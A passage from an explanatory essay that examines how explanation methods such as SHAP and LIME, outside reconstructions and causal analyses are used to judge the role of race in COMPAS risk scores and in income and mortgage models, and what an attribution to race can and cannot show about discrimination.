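The choice of inputs was also odd, because the seven columns included whether the defendant was rearrested within two years, which nobody could have known when the COMPAS tool gave its rating. The measurements of disagreement still describe the models the researchers trained. But those models could use a later arrest to predict an earlier rating, so their attributions, including any to race, are poor evidence about how the tool works.

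In a follow-up study, 25 people looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68 percent of their responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86 percent of responses about which explanation they would rely on, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, which may reflect its popularity more than its accuracy.

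*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. Such models may be easier to work with, but high agreement could then result from the training, so it would be even weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

### Equal quality across racial groups

An explanation method might work well on average but worse for one group. Dai and colleagues tested for this by calculating a quality score for every person and comparing the group averages:

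gap = average score in group 1 − average score in group 0

They applied six methods (SHAP, LIME, a related method called MAPLE, and three that use gradients) to logistic regressions and neural networks. They compared racial groups in COMPAS, and men and women in a credit data set and a student data set. Besides the tests described above, they counted how many columns received an attribution above 0.01 and measured how much explanations changed when they reran a method on the same person. They split the data at random five times, retrained the models each time, and checked whether the group averages differed consistently.

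Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant gap. On COMPAS it was 12 of 54:

| Test on COMPAS | Methods with a gap, logistic regression | Methods with a gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering weights | None | Not possible |
| Altering low-ranked columns | SHAP | SHAP, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, plain gradient |
| Stability | Plain gradient | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradient |
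| Number of columns above 0.01 | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | None |
| Repeated runs | None | None |

If there were no real differences, a 5 percent threshold would produce about eight significant results in 162 comparisons, so 30 is more than chance would suggest. But the evidence for any single entry in the table is weak. With five averages per group, the lowest p-value this kind of test can normally produce is 0.008, even if every average in one group is higher than every average in the other. A standard correction for 54 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.001, which five trials can't provide. The trials also reuse many of the same defendants. And a p-value doesn't show how large a gap is, or which group gets the worse explanations. (The leaderboards on the OpenXAI website do show the size of such gaps, but not their direction.)

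Dai and colleagues say that a gap in stability or in the number of columns may come from the model, but that a gap in fidelity always indicates a problem with the explanation method. The claim about fidelity seems too strong for the test that alters columns. In a logistic regression, noise that moves a person's log-odds by 0.2 changes the prediction by about five percentage points if the predicted risk is 50 percent, but by about three if it is 20 percent. Two groups with different average risks can therefore have different fidelity scores even if everyone gets a perfect explanation.

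The results on the credit data fit this. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the logistic regression's weights equally well for men and women (p = 1.0). But when the researchers altered low-ranked columns, both methods showed a significant gap between men and women (p = 0.032). In COMPAS, where the base rates of Black and white defendants differ by 12 points, a gap on this test could come from the model's predictions as easily as from the explanations.

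A more recent definition, from *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is that people who are alike in every relevant column should have the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Under this definition, one would compare Black and white defendants with similar records instead of comparing raw averages for all Black and all white defendants. Deciding which columns are relevant is still difficult when the number of prior offences partly reflects policing.

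### What causes the gaps

Mhasawade and colleagues studied the causes of such gaps by simulating 20,000 people in two groups, so that they could change one property of the data at a time. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks and explained them with LIME. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom LIME's simple model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the model it was explaining. The table shows the largest difference in fidelity between the groups under each condition.

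| Condition | Largest gap in fidelity |
|---|---|
| The same facts predict different outcomes in the two groups (*concept shift*) | 27.6 points |
| The training data omit part of one group's range (*covariate shift*) | 4.5 points |
| One group is a small share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a column that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

All four figures are for neural networks. Adding data on more people from the smaller group, a common first suggestion, would have addressed only one of the minor causes.

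Concept shift resembles Mayson's account of New Orleans, where three arrests meant less in a Black man's record than in a white man's. But the simulation was much more extreme, because in the condition with the 27.6-point gap, a higher value in one column made the outcome more likely for one group and less likely for the other. Prior offences in Broward County probably predict more arrests in both groups, though to different degrees, so the effect in COMPAS would presumably be smaller.

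Removing the sensitive attribute made this problem worse. The neural network with the 27.6-point gap had no column for group membership. With the column included, the gap was 5.9 points. The logistic regressions had gaps below one point because LIME fits a linear model, which can easily approximate another linear model, even one that misses the difference between the groups.

The results on real data were less clear. Mhasawade and colleagues used the Adult census data to predict income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Removing sex from the neural network reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, the opposite of what happened in the simulation. They didn't test COMPAS or any method other than LIME, so their work suggests possible reasons for the racial gaps that Dai and colleagues found but doesn't establish which apply. They call for benchmark data with known causes, which they say don't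 yet exist for this purpose.

### Models trained on different samples

All of these tests start from a trained model, but training on a slightly different sample of the same data can produce a model that makes a different prediction for the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They set aside some defendants, drew many random samples with replacement from the rest, and trained a model on each sample. They then compared the models' predictions for the defendants set aside.

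Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two of these models agree about a person. If B models make a prediction, with B₀ predicting no rearrest and B₁ predicting rearrest, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A self-consistency of 1 means every model agrees, and a value near 0.5 means the models are evenly split. With 101 models, a value below 0.7 means at least 19 disagree with the majority.

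Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, and repeated the experiment with ten different test groups. About half of the COMPAS defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which sample the researcher drew. The distribution was nearly the same for the two racial groups. In an older version of the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

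This limits what we can learn from an explanation of one COMPAS model. Suppose SHAP correctly shows that prior offences pushed a defendant into the "will be rearrested" class. If 50 of 101 equally reasonable models put the defendant in the other class, the explanation is accurate for that one model but isn't a good account of what the data imply about the defendant. None of the tests above would detect this, because they examine one model at a time.

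These results concern yes-or-no predictions, though, and attributions may vary less. A change in predicted risk from 49 to 51 percent reverses the predicted class but barely changes the probability, which is what SHAP usually explains. The results also don't show how much an attribution to race would vary, because Cooper and colleagues left sensitive attributes out of the inputs. A researcher can measure that by retraining the model on many samples and reporting the range of attributions for race.

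### Which results carry over to other data

Some findings follow from the mathematics and apply to any data set. The plain gradient always ranks features in the same order as a logistic regression's weights, SHAP often doesn't, and tests that add noise tend to favour methods that also add noise. Repeating these comparisons on COMPAS therefore adds little.

The amount of disagreement between methods generalizes less well to other data. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German credit data, which have 20 columns, than on COMPAS, and suggest that more columns give methods more ways to differ. They found even more for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. We therefore can't use the COMPAS scores to predict how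 much methods will disagree on Communities and Crime. Near-duplicate columns in that data set are another difficulty. If one method selects the share of families with two parents and another selects the share of children living with two parents, feature agreement counts this as a complete mismatch.

The low self-consistency of COMPAS models probably has a lot to do with how hard rearrest is to predict. The COMPAS tool's own ratings match the outcome only 65 percent of the time. When the available columns predict the outcome poorly, many people end up near the cutoff between the two classes. Data with a more predictable outcome should produce fewer arbitrary predictions, as the Adult results suggest.

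Differences in explanation quality between racial groups are the hardest results to generalize. They can change with the label, the model, the number of top columns and the base rates, and the 12 gaps on COMPAS came from a single combination of label and columns. Mhasawade and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to make LIME equally faithful for different groups, which helped with neural networks on income, law school and hospital data but not on a recidivism data set. To learn whether a method explains a particular model equally well for Black and white people, a researcher will have to test the method on that model.

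## What outside analyses found about race in the real COMPAS score

The tests described so far use a research model, which the researcher can run on any row, real or altered. Outsiders can't run the COMPAS tool this way. They have the scores it gave in Broward County and some of the facts behind those scores, so they fit their own model to the scores and examine the role of race in that model. Several groups have done this since 2016, and their answers differ, partly because they made different guesses about the hidden formula and partly because they asked different questions.

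### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to its 6,172 filtered rows. The label was whether the tool had rated a defendant medium or high risk, as opposed to low. Leaving out the terms for smaller racial groups, the result was:

log-odds of a higher score = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × prior offences + 0.221 (if female) − 0.311 (if charged with a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if arrested again within two years)

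The coefficient of 0.477 compares Black defendants with white defendants who match on everything else in the formula. It equals the effect of about 1.8 prior offences, and means the odds of a higher score are e^0.477 = 1.61 times as high for a Black defendant.

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. This is less than the 61 percent increase in odds because raising the odds by some percentage raises the probability by a smaller percentage. For example, a probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.61 raises the probability only to 62 percent. The increase in probability depends on the starting probability, and ProPublica used that of the regression's *reference person*, for whom every term after the constant is zero. This is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and wasn't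 arrested again. The formula gives him a 17.9 percent chance of a higher score and a Black man with the same details a 25.9 percent chance, which is 1.45 times as high.

For other defendants, the same formula gives other ratios:

| Defendant | Chance if white | Chance if Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man over 45, misdemeanour, no prior offences, no new arrest | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.57 |
| Reference person | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
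| Man under 25, felony, three prior offences, new arrest | 78.2% | 85.2% | 1.09 |

The "45 percent more likely" figure is correct for one kind of defendant, but for a young man with a record it is 9 percent. The odds ratio is 1.61 in every row only because the regression has no terms that let the effect of race vary with age or record. ProPublica used the same kind of conversion to get its figure of 77 percent for the tool's separate violence score.

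Like the imitation models of Krishna and colleagues, ProPublica's regression uses later arrest as an input. ProPublica included it to adjust for the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. That makes sense for testing whether people with the same record and later outcome got the same scores, but not for working out how COMPAS calculates a score.

### The age curve and Northpointe's reply

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct the calculation itself. They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

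violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three inputs are *subscales*, each calculated from several items on the COMPAS questionnaire. The general recidivism score, which most research uses, has subscales for criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse. Neither list includes race. Both formulas produce a raw score, which Northpointe converts to the 1 to 10 scale by comparing it with a local population.

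Rudin and colleagues studied how age enters the general score by looking at the lowest raw score at each age. A 30-year-old who has just been arrested for the first time and has the lowest possible value on every subscale has the lowest score possible at that age, and that score depends only on age. The lowest scores follow a curve as age rises, whereas the guide's formula, taken literally, would put them on a straight line. Each extra year lowers the raw score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 points from there to about 50, and by 0.021 points after that.

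This method works even though many of the tool's inputs are missing from the data, but at nearly every age, the data must include someone with the minimum score on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this requirement for criminal history. They couldn't check it for work, education or drug use, and they fitted the curve to only 100 people. If every 40-year-old in the data had some problem with work, for example, the curve would be too high at 40.

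Northpointe replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that the guide was written for practitioners and not meant to cover transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and answer that the description "is an equation". They add that Northpointe seems to agree that the score may depend nonlinearly on age. Readers still take the equation literally. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing the guide, presents the violence score as a "simple weighted sum".

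Northpointe also objected to the statement that COMPAS is based on 137 variables. Northpointe was right that this number is misleading for any one score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of them. Northpointe also said that every agency using the tool can already see its variables and scoring process, but Rudin and colleagues respond that the defendant can't see them.

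### Did ProPublica assume a straight line?

The dispute over age affects conclusions about race because Black defendants in the Broward County data tend to be younger than white defendants. If a regression models age incorrectly, part of the effect of being young can appear as an effect of race.

An early version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) said that ProPublica's analysis was invalid because it "assumed linearity in age". ProPublica's published table shows that it did not. The regression has one term for people under 25 and another for people over 45, and it treats everyone in between as a single group. The 2020 version of the paper drops this claim and says instead that three broad age bands are a poor approximation, particularly for younger people.

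The revised objection is reasonable. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted, the raw score falls by about 0.87 points between the ages of 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression puts everyone in that range in a single age band. If Black defendants in the band are younger on average than white defendants, their scores will be higher for that reason alone, and the regression will attribute the difference to race.

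But this shows only that 0.477 may be too large, not that the right number is zero. One way to test this is to add a curved age term to the regression and see how far the race coefficient falls. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that such a term could reduce the problem, but say this misses their larger point that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula is secret. They based their own conclusion about race on a comparison of prediction errors.

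### What nearly equal error proves

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each defendant's general raw score and trained models to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, including age at first arrest. They trained each kind of model twice, once with race as an input and once without. The table gives the root mean square error, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction was, in raw-score points.

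| Type of model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

(The 2018 version has 0.520 instead of 0.521.) Because the two columns are so close, they concluded that the tool depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

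The errors with and without race are close, but average error is a poor way to detect a small difference that affects everyone in a group. Suppose half of all defendants are Black and their scores are *d* points higher than those of other defendants with the same age and record. Leaving race out of the model then adds d²/4 to the mean squared error. For boosted trees, the squared error rises by 0.521² − 0.506² = 0.0154, so *d* is about 0.25 points. The other three models give about 0.20 to 0.22. For a defendant in his twenties, each additional year of age lowers the score by 0.056 points, so a gap of this size equals being about four years younger. This rough calculation assumes that race is unrelated to the other inputs. If they are related, the gap would have to be larger to produce the same change in error.

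So the table is compatible with a racial gap that a defendant might care about, but such a gap wouldn't show that the formula uses race. Rudin and colleagues had all four criminal involvement items but none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on drug use, so they were missing 22 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score. Suppose the tool adds one point for being unemployed, and among defendants with the same age and record, 45 percent of Black defendants are unemployed compared with 25 percent of others. Black defendants in that group would then score 0.2 points higher on average, although the formula doesn't use race.

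Even if models with and without race had exactly equal errors, the COMPAS formula could still use race, because the other inputs might predict race well enough to replace it. Northpointe made the same kind of objection about age. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age to check that their curve captured its whole effect, and found similar errors. Northpointe pointed out that both sets of models used age at first arrest, which is closely related to age.

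I think the comparison supports a more limited conclusion than the one Rudin and colleagues drew. Outsiders can approximate the scores almost as well without race as with it, so ProPublica's regression isn't good evidence that the tool uses race. But this doesn't mean that Black and white defendants with the same age and record get the same scores, and the errors suggest that they don't quite.

The models also left a lot unexplained. Criminal history predicted the scores surprisingly poorly, and some people with long records had the lowest possible violence score, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. Rudin and colleagues suspect data-entry mistakes in some of these cases. Part of the problem was that they had counted charges, while Northpointe told them that the tool counts arrests. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the relationship was somewhat clearer.

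### How far good imitations can differ

The two boosted-tree models in the table have nearly the same error, but one uses race and the other doesn't have it as an input. SHAP would therefore give race some attribution in the first model and none in the second, but that wouldn't show us which model is more like the COMPAS tool.

One response is to study all the good models together. As Rudin and colleagues describe it, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici did this in 2019. They considered every model of a given kind that approximates COMPAS well, and measured the most and the least that any of them depends on race. If the least is zero, race isn't needed to reproduce the scores. If every good model relies on race, then race, or something related to it that the data don't record, must affect the scores.

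This range is more informative than an attribution from one model, but it doesn't show where COMPAS falls within it. COMPAS may even fall outside it, because it uses questionnaire answers that none of the models have.

In 2018, Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou imitated the COMPAS scores with a *generalized additive model*, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The contribution of age or race can be read directly from such a model, without a separate explanation method. Rudin and colleagues think this is probably the right form for COMPAS, but they reject the results because the model used only ProPublica's columns. If age is related to the missing questionnaire answers, the age curve will include part of their effect.

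That is a good objection, and it also applies to Rudin and colleagues' own conclusion about race. Their study of the lowest scores at each age was designed to avoid the problem of missing answers, but the comparison of errors with and without race was not.

### Error rates are a separate question

ProPublica's best-known finding comes from comparing the tool's ratings with later arrests in the 7,214-row file, not from its regression. The comparison requires no guesses about the tool's formula.

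| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those without a new arrest, share rated medium or high (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low (false negative rate) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share with a new arrest (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| Of those rated low, share with a new arrest | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Northpointe argued in defence that a given rating means about the same thing for both groups, which the last two rows measure. The precision figures are similar. ProPublica also found that the tool ranked people by risk about equally well in each group. It put pairs of white defendants in the right order 62.5 percent of the time and pairs of Black defendants 62.3 percent of the time.

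Both sides can be right because the four rates are tied together by the base rate, *p*:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

In this file, the base rate *p* is 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. If the tool had the same precision (61 percent) and the same false negative rate (37 percent) for both groups, the false positive rates would still be about 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported therefore follows from the difference in base rates. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) cites Alexandra Chouldechova's proof that an imperfect tool can't have equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups whose base rates differ.

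The gap is still harmful. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white defendants who were not arrested again to get a higher-risk rating, and three times as likely when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. But the gap is weak evidence of what is in the formula, because Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

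The rows of the table give conflicting results on which group the tool treats more harshly. The false positives suggest that it overrated Black defendants' risk. But among people rated low risk, Black defendants were more likely to be arrested again, which suggests that the tool underrated their risk.

### Causal reanalyses of the scores

More recent papers use causal methods to try to estimate how a defendant's score would change if their race were different, not just how scores differ between groups. Researchers have to assume which variables cause which, and in the COMPAS data the answer depends largely on those assumptions.

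Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that race causes higher scores for Black defendants. They reweighted or matched defendants so that the Black and non-Black groups were similar on the recorded characteristics, then compared their scores. They also used a *causal forest*, which makes such comparisons within many small groups. They report that Black defendants score 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar non-Black defendants, depending on the method.

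This is a causal effect only if the groups are alike in everything else that affects the score. The article says it controls for criminal history, but the variables listed in its appendix include no count of prior offences or arrests. They include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, and legal and custody status. Two people can match on all of these and have very different criminal records, so the estimate may include the effect of those differences. ProPublica's regression was better in this respect because it adjusted for prior offences.

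Another listed variable is the recommended level of supervision. If officials base that recommendation on the score, as seems likely, matching on it hides part of any racial gap. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. It also averages three COMPAS scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, because the 60,789 rows contain all three in equal numbers.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that algorithms like COMPAS amplify bias. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. The researchers trained a logistic regression on these scores, and in its predictions the ratio rose to 2.66. The article calls the data the tool's "training dataset", but the scores in it are the tool's output, so the experiment shows that an imitation of COMPAS can have a larger racial gap than COMPAS itself. Some increase is unsurprising because,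 as in the linear model of community crime rates, predictions leave out the variation that the inputs can't explain.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* reaches nearly the opposite result, that race has a direct effect of exactly zero on the score. The researchers reduced every variable to two values, such as under or over 30, and at most two prior offences or more than two. They ran an algorithm that uses statistical patterns to find which causal diagrams could have produced the data, and narrowed these down using their own background knowledge. In the diagram they settled on, no chain of causes leads from race to the score, directly or through prior offences, so the zero follows from the diagram and isn't an estimate of how much race matters.

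The remaining effect is a *spurious effect*, meaning an association that comes from unmeasured causes of both race and the score, such as zip code (the paper's example). The estimate is 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points. The raw difference between Black defendants and everyone else in the chance of a score above 5 is 25.4 points, so the method attributes the whole gap to unmeasured causes.

The paper interprets this as how much more likely a non-Black person would have been to get a high score if they had been Black. That contradicts its own diagram, in which changing someone's race would not change their score. The diagram also implies that race does not affect a person's recorded offences, which is hard to believe if police arrest some groups more readily than others.

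### Causal studies of rearrest

The other two studies are about new arrests, so they can't show how the tool calculates its scores. Han and colleagues ask whether race still predicts how soon someone is arrested again after accounting for the tool's rating. They assume that race doesn't directly make anyone reoffend sooner, given a person's circumstances and rating. If so, any racial difference in how soon people with the same rating are rearrested must come from circumstances that the rating doesn't reflect.

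One outside analysis compared how quickly Black and white defendants in each risk category were rearrested, and shuffled the race labels within each category to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. It detected no difference in the first months. Among people rated low risk, a difference became detectable after about nine months, and it persisted when comparing only people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale. This fits ProPublica's finding that Black defendants had higher rearrest rates in every risk category.

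The early result is weak evidence of equality, because few people have been rearrested after a few months, so a real difference would be hard to detect. The later result suggests that the score leaves out something related to race. Han and colleagues mention housing, employment and social support as possible explanations. Policing could also contribute, since the outcome is an arrest.

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation instead of using the COMPAS score, although the report's subtitle mentions COMPAS. In the simulation, race, sex and age affect a person's prior offences and current charge, and all five affect rearrest. They randomly redrew one characteristic, kept the other sources of chance fixed, and measured how much the simulated outcomes changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, age scored 0.13, race 0.05 and sex 0.03. Among defendants over 45, race scored 0.10.

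These numbers include any effect of race that works through prior offences, so they should differ from a SHAP value for race in a model that uses prior offences as an input. The simulation also draws race and age independently, although Black defendants in the real data tend to be younger. Because the outcome is rearrest rather than the COMPAS score, Xiong and Gao's figure for race would be the same if Broward County had never bought the tool, provided the same people had been arrested.

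## Deciding whether an attribution to race is evidence of discrimination

Researchers who explain their own model do not have to guess how it works, as outsiders do with the COMPAS tool. Even so, it would take several more inferences to show from a large attribution to race that anyone discriminated.

### From an attribution to discrimination

The inference runs through five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

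1. *The explanation is faithful.* This requires tests on the model in question, including repeated runs, because a method that describes one model well can fail on another.
2. *The model uses race.* If so, changing the race column and nothing else changes the output for at least some people. Anyone who can run the model can check this without SHAP or LIME.
3. *Scores differ by group.* This requires average scores or error rates for each group.
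4. *Decisions follow the scores.* This requires records of what judges or lenders did, ideally including similar cases in which they had no score.
5. *The difference is wrongful or unlawful.* This requires a legal or moral standard, and facts about why the groups differ.

Establishing one claim does little to establish the next. A model can give groups different scores without using race, and a judge can ignore a score that differs by race. Results from a research model can never establish the fourth claim, because nobody uses the model to make decisions. For the COMPAS tool, ProPublica's comparison of error rates supports the third claim, but nobody outside the company can check the second. For Communities and Crime, even the third claim is about places, and drawing conclusions about residents from it would be an ecological fallacy.

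### Two models with opposite answers

The earlier example with two columns shows how far the second and third claims can come apart. Half the people have R = 1. Of these, 60 percent have a prior record, compared with 30 percent of people with R = 0. The *race-blind model* predicts 0.2 + 0.4P. The *adjusted model* also subtracts 0.12 for everyone with R = 1:

prediction = 0.2 + 0.4P − 0.12R

The attributions below come from SHAP with independent filling-in.

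| | Race-blind model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to race if R = 1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Attribution to race if R = 0 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Average score, R = 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Average score, R = 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Score with a prior record, R = 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Score with a prior record, R = 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Anyone who judged fairness by the attribution would accept the race-blind model, which gives one group much higher scores, and object to the adjusted model, which gives both groups the same average score. Conditional filling-in doesn't solve the problem. For a person with R = 1 and a prior record, it attributes 0.03 to race in the race-blind model and −0.02 in the adjusted one, so the attribution is still nonzero when the average scores are equal.

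Equal averages don't make the adjusted model fair, though. Among people with a prior record, those with R = 0 get a score of 0.60 and those with R = 1 get 0.48, only because their race differs. Equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions either. A judge who uses the adjusted model and detains everyone with a score above 0.5 will detain 30 percent of people with R = 0 and nobody with R = 1. If the cutoff is 0.4, the judge will detain 30 percent of people with R = 0 and 60 percent of people with R = 1, the same rates as with the race-blind model.

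Which model is more accurate depends on what a prior record means. Suppose a record indicates the same risk in both groups, and 44 percent of people with R = 1 and 32 percent of people with R = 0 will commit another offence. The race-blind model is then right on average for both groups, and the adjusted model underestimates the risk of people with R = 1 by 12 points. Suppose instead that 32 percent of each group will commit another offence, and that people with R = 1 have more records only because police search them more often. The adjusted model is then right on average, and the race-blind model overestimates the risk of people with R = 1 by 12 points. The attributions are the same in both cases, because SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Labels based on arrests may not distinguish the two cases either, since the same policing affects who is arrested.

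Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, describe this kind of problem in terms of causal paths. They imagine a college where admission depends on an applicant's qualifications, department and gender, and where women apply more often to certain departments. The direct path from gender to admission is unfair, but the path through the choice of department could be fair or unfair. It would be unfair, for example, if the college had lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, and arguably also if society had discouraged women from applying to the others. Chiappa and Isaac say it may be impossible to decide such questions from a data set alone.

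They argue that concentrated policing of certain neighbourhoods creates a path from race to arrest in the COMPAS data. If that path is unfair, equal error rates and equal precision are both the wrong tests, because a model that predicted every arrest perfectly would pass both and still reproduce any unfairness in the arrests. They conclude that the conflict between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's is irrelevant here. That seems too strong, because a causal diagram shows where an unfair path could run, but not how much of the difference in Broward County's arrest rates comes from it. If the share is small, unequal error rates still matter.

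### Why deleting the race column settles nothing

Developers sometimes respond to a complaint about race by deleting the race column, but the race-blind model has no such column and its average scores still differ by 12 points between the groups. Deleting race can also create a gap. Suppose the adjusted model, which gives both groups the same average score, matches people's true risks exactly, and someone retrains it on the same outcomes without R. The best linear fit is then about 0.16 + 0.36P, which gives an average of 0.375 for people with R = 1 and 0.265 for people with R = 0. Race no longer gets an attribution, but the groups' average scores now differ by 11 points.

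Results on real data are mixed. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, trained random forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult census data and newer census data from California and Louisiana. They then retrained each model without race. The table shows how much more often each model predicted a high income for white people than for Black people.

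| Data set | Gap with race as an input | Gap without race |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994) | 9.9 points | 10.2 points |
| California (2023) | 13.7 points | 12.4 points |
| Louisiana (2023) | 26.1 points | 15.5 points |

The study's significance tests imply a standard error of one to two points for each gap, so the changes in the Adult and California data could be due to chance. In Louisiana, deleting race removed about two-fifths of the gap. The models lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy. The only way to find out which of these results a new data set will give is to retrain without race and compare the groups again.

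### Explanations as bias detectors

Papanikou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations can reveal that a model treats groups differently. They explained predictions for up to 100 people per group and outcome, averaged the attributions within each group, and compared the averages. Besides SHAP and LIME, they used DiCE, which looks for a small set of changes to a person's details that would reverse the prediction.

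The explanations mostly pointed in the same direction as the gaps in predictions. Sex and race tended to raise the predicted chance of a high income for men and white people and lower it for women and Black people. DiCE also had to change Black people's details more than white people's to turn a low-income prediction into a high-income one, with average distances of 5.6 and 4.1 in the Adult data. The changes often included race, which may help to show that a model relies on race but is useless as advice to the person.

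The size of an attribution was a poorer guide to discrimination. The table compares SHAP's attributions to sex, among people predicted to have a high income, with the gap between how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women.

| Data set | Difference in average attribution to sex | Gap with sex as an input | Gap without sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.165 | 0.152 |
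| California | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Louisiana | 0.194 | 0.256 | 0.129 |

The difference in attributions was five times as large in California as in the Adult data, but the gap between men and women was smaller. The attributions correspond more closely to how much the gap shrank when the researchers deleted the sex column. It fell by 0.013 in the Adult data, 0.044 in California and 0.127 in Louisiana. Three data sets aren't enough to establish a pattern, but this one makes sense, because an attribution to sex estimates how much the model relies on the sex column, and in the Adult data other columns, such as marital status, carry much of the same information.

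Averaging attributions without their plus and minus signs can also hide which group a model favours. When Papanikou and colleagues ignored the signs in LIME's results for the Adult data, sex appeared to matter about equally for men and women. With the signs included, sex mostly lowered predictions for women. Similarly, the adjusted model's average attribution to race is 0.06 for both groups without signs, even though the model favours one of them.

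They conclude that explanations have potential for detecting bias if researchers use them carefully. The experiment only partly supports this, because every model in it predicted high incomes at different rates for different groups. It therefore can't show how often explanations would falsely indicate bias in a model without such a gap.

### Using an attribution as a lead

Attributions are often good enough to use as leads, which have to be worth following up but don't have to prove anything. Comparing scores by group can show a gap, but not which of a hundred columns to examine. When Papanikou and colleagues deleted sex from the Adult data, SHAP's attributions to marital status and relationship (whether someone is a husband or a wife, for example) rose sharply. An auditor who saw this in a lender's model would know to ask why a loan decision should depend on being a husband, and could retrain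 the model without that column to see what changes.

Attributions can also expose mistakes that have nothing to do with prejudice. If a model trained on the COMPAS data relied heavily on the date of a defendant's score, an auditor would notice the column's oddly high ranking and find the 998 people ProPublica wrongly kept. The auditor could then confirm the mistake from the data without relying on SHAP.

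A low attribution to race is much less useful, because a model that uses proxies for race would be expected to produce one. Developers can also build models that hide their reliance on race from such explanations, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes. An auditor who finds no attribution to race should therefore still compare scores across racial groups.

### Race in mortgage decisions

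Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, compared SHAP with causal estimates on data that record real decisions, 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white ones. The study divided the estimated effect of race, 7.9 percentage points, into two parts:

- The *direct effect* is the difference in rejection rates that would remain if Black and white applicants had the same financial profiles, drawn from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods.
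- The *indirect effect* is how much more often lenders reject Black applicants because their finances differ from those of white applicants.

The direct effect was 1.9 points and the indirect effect was 6.1 points. Of the indirect effect, the study assigned 2.4 points to debt relative to income, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income, and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. In a model trained on the same applications, SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race.

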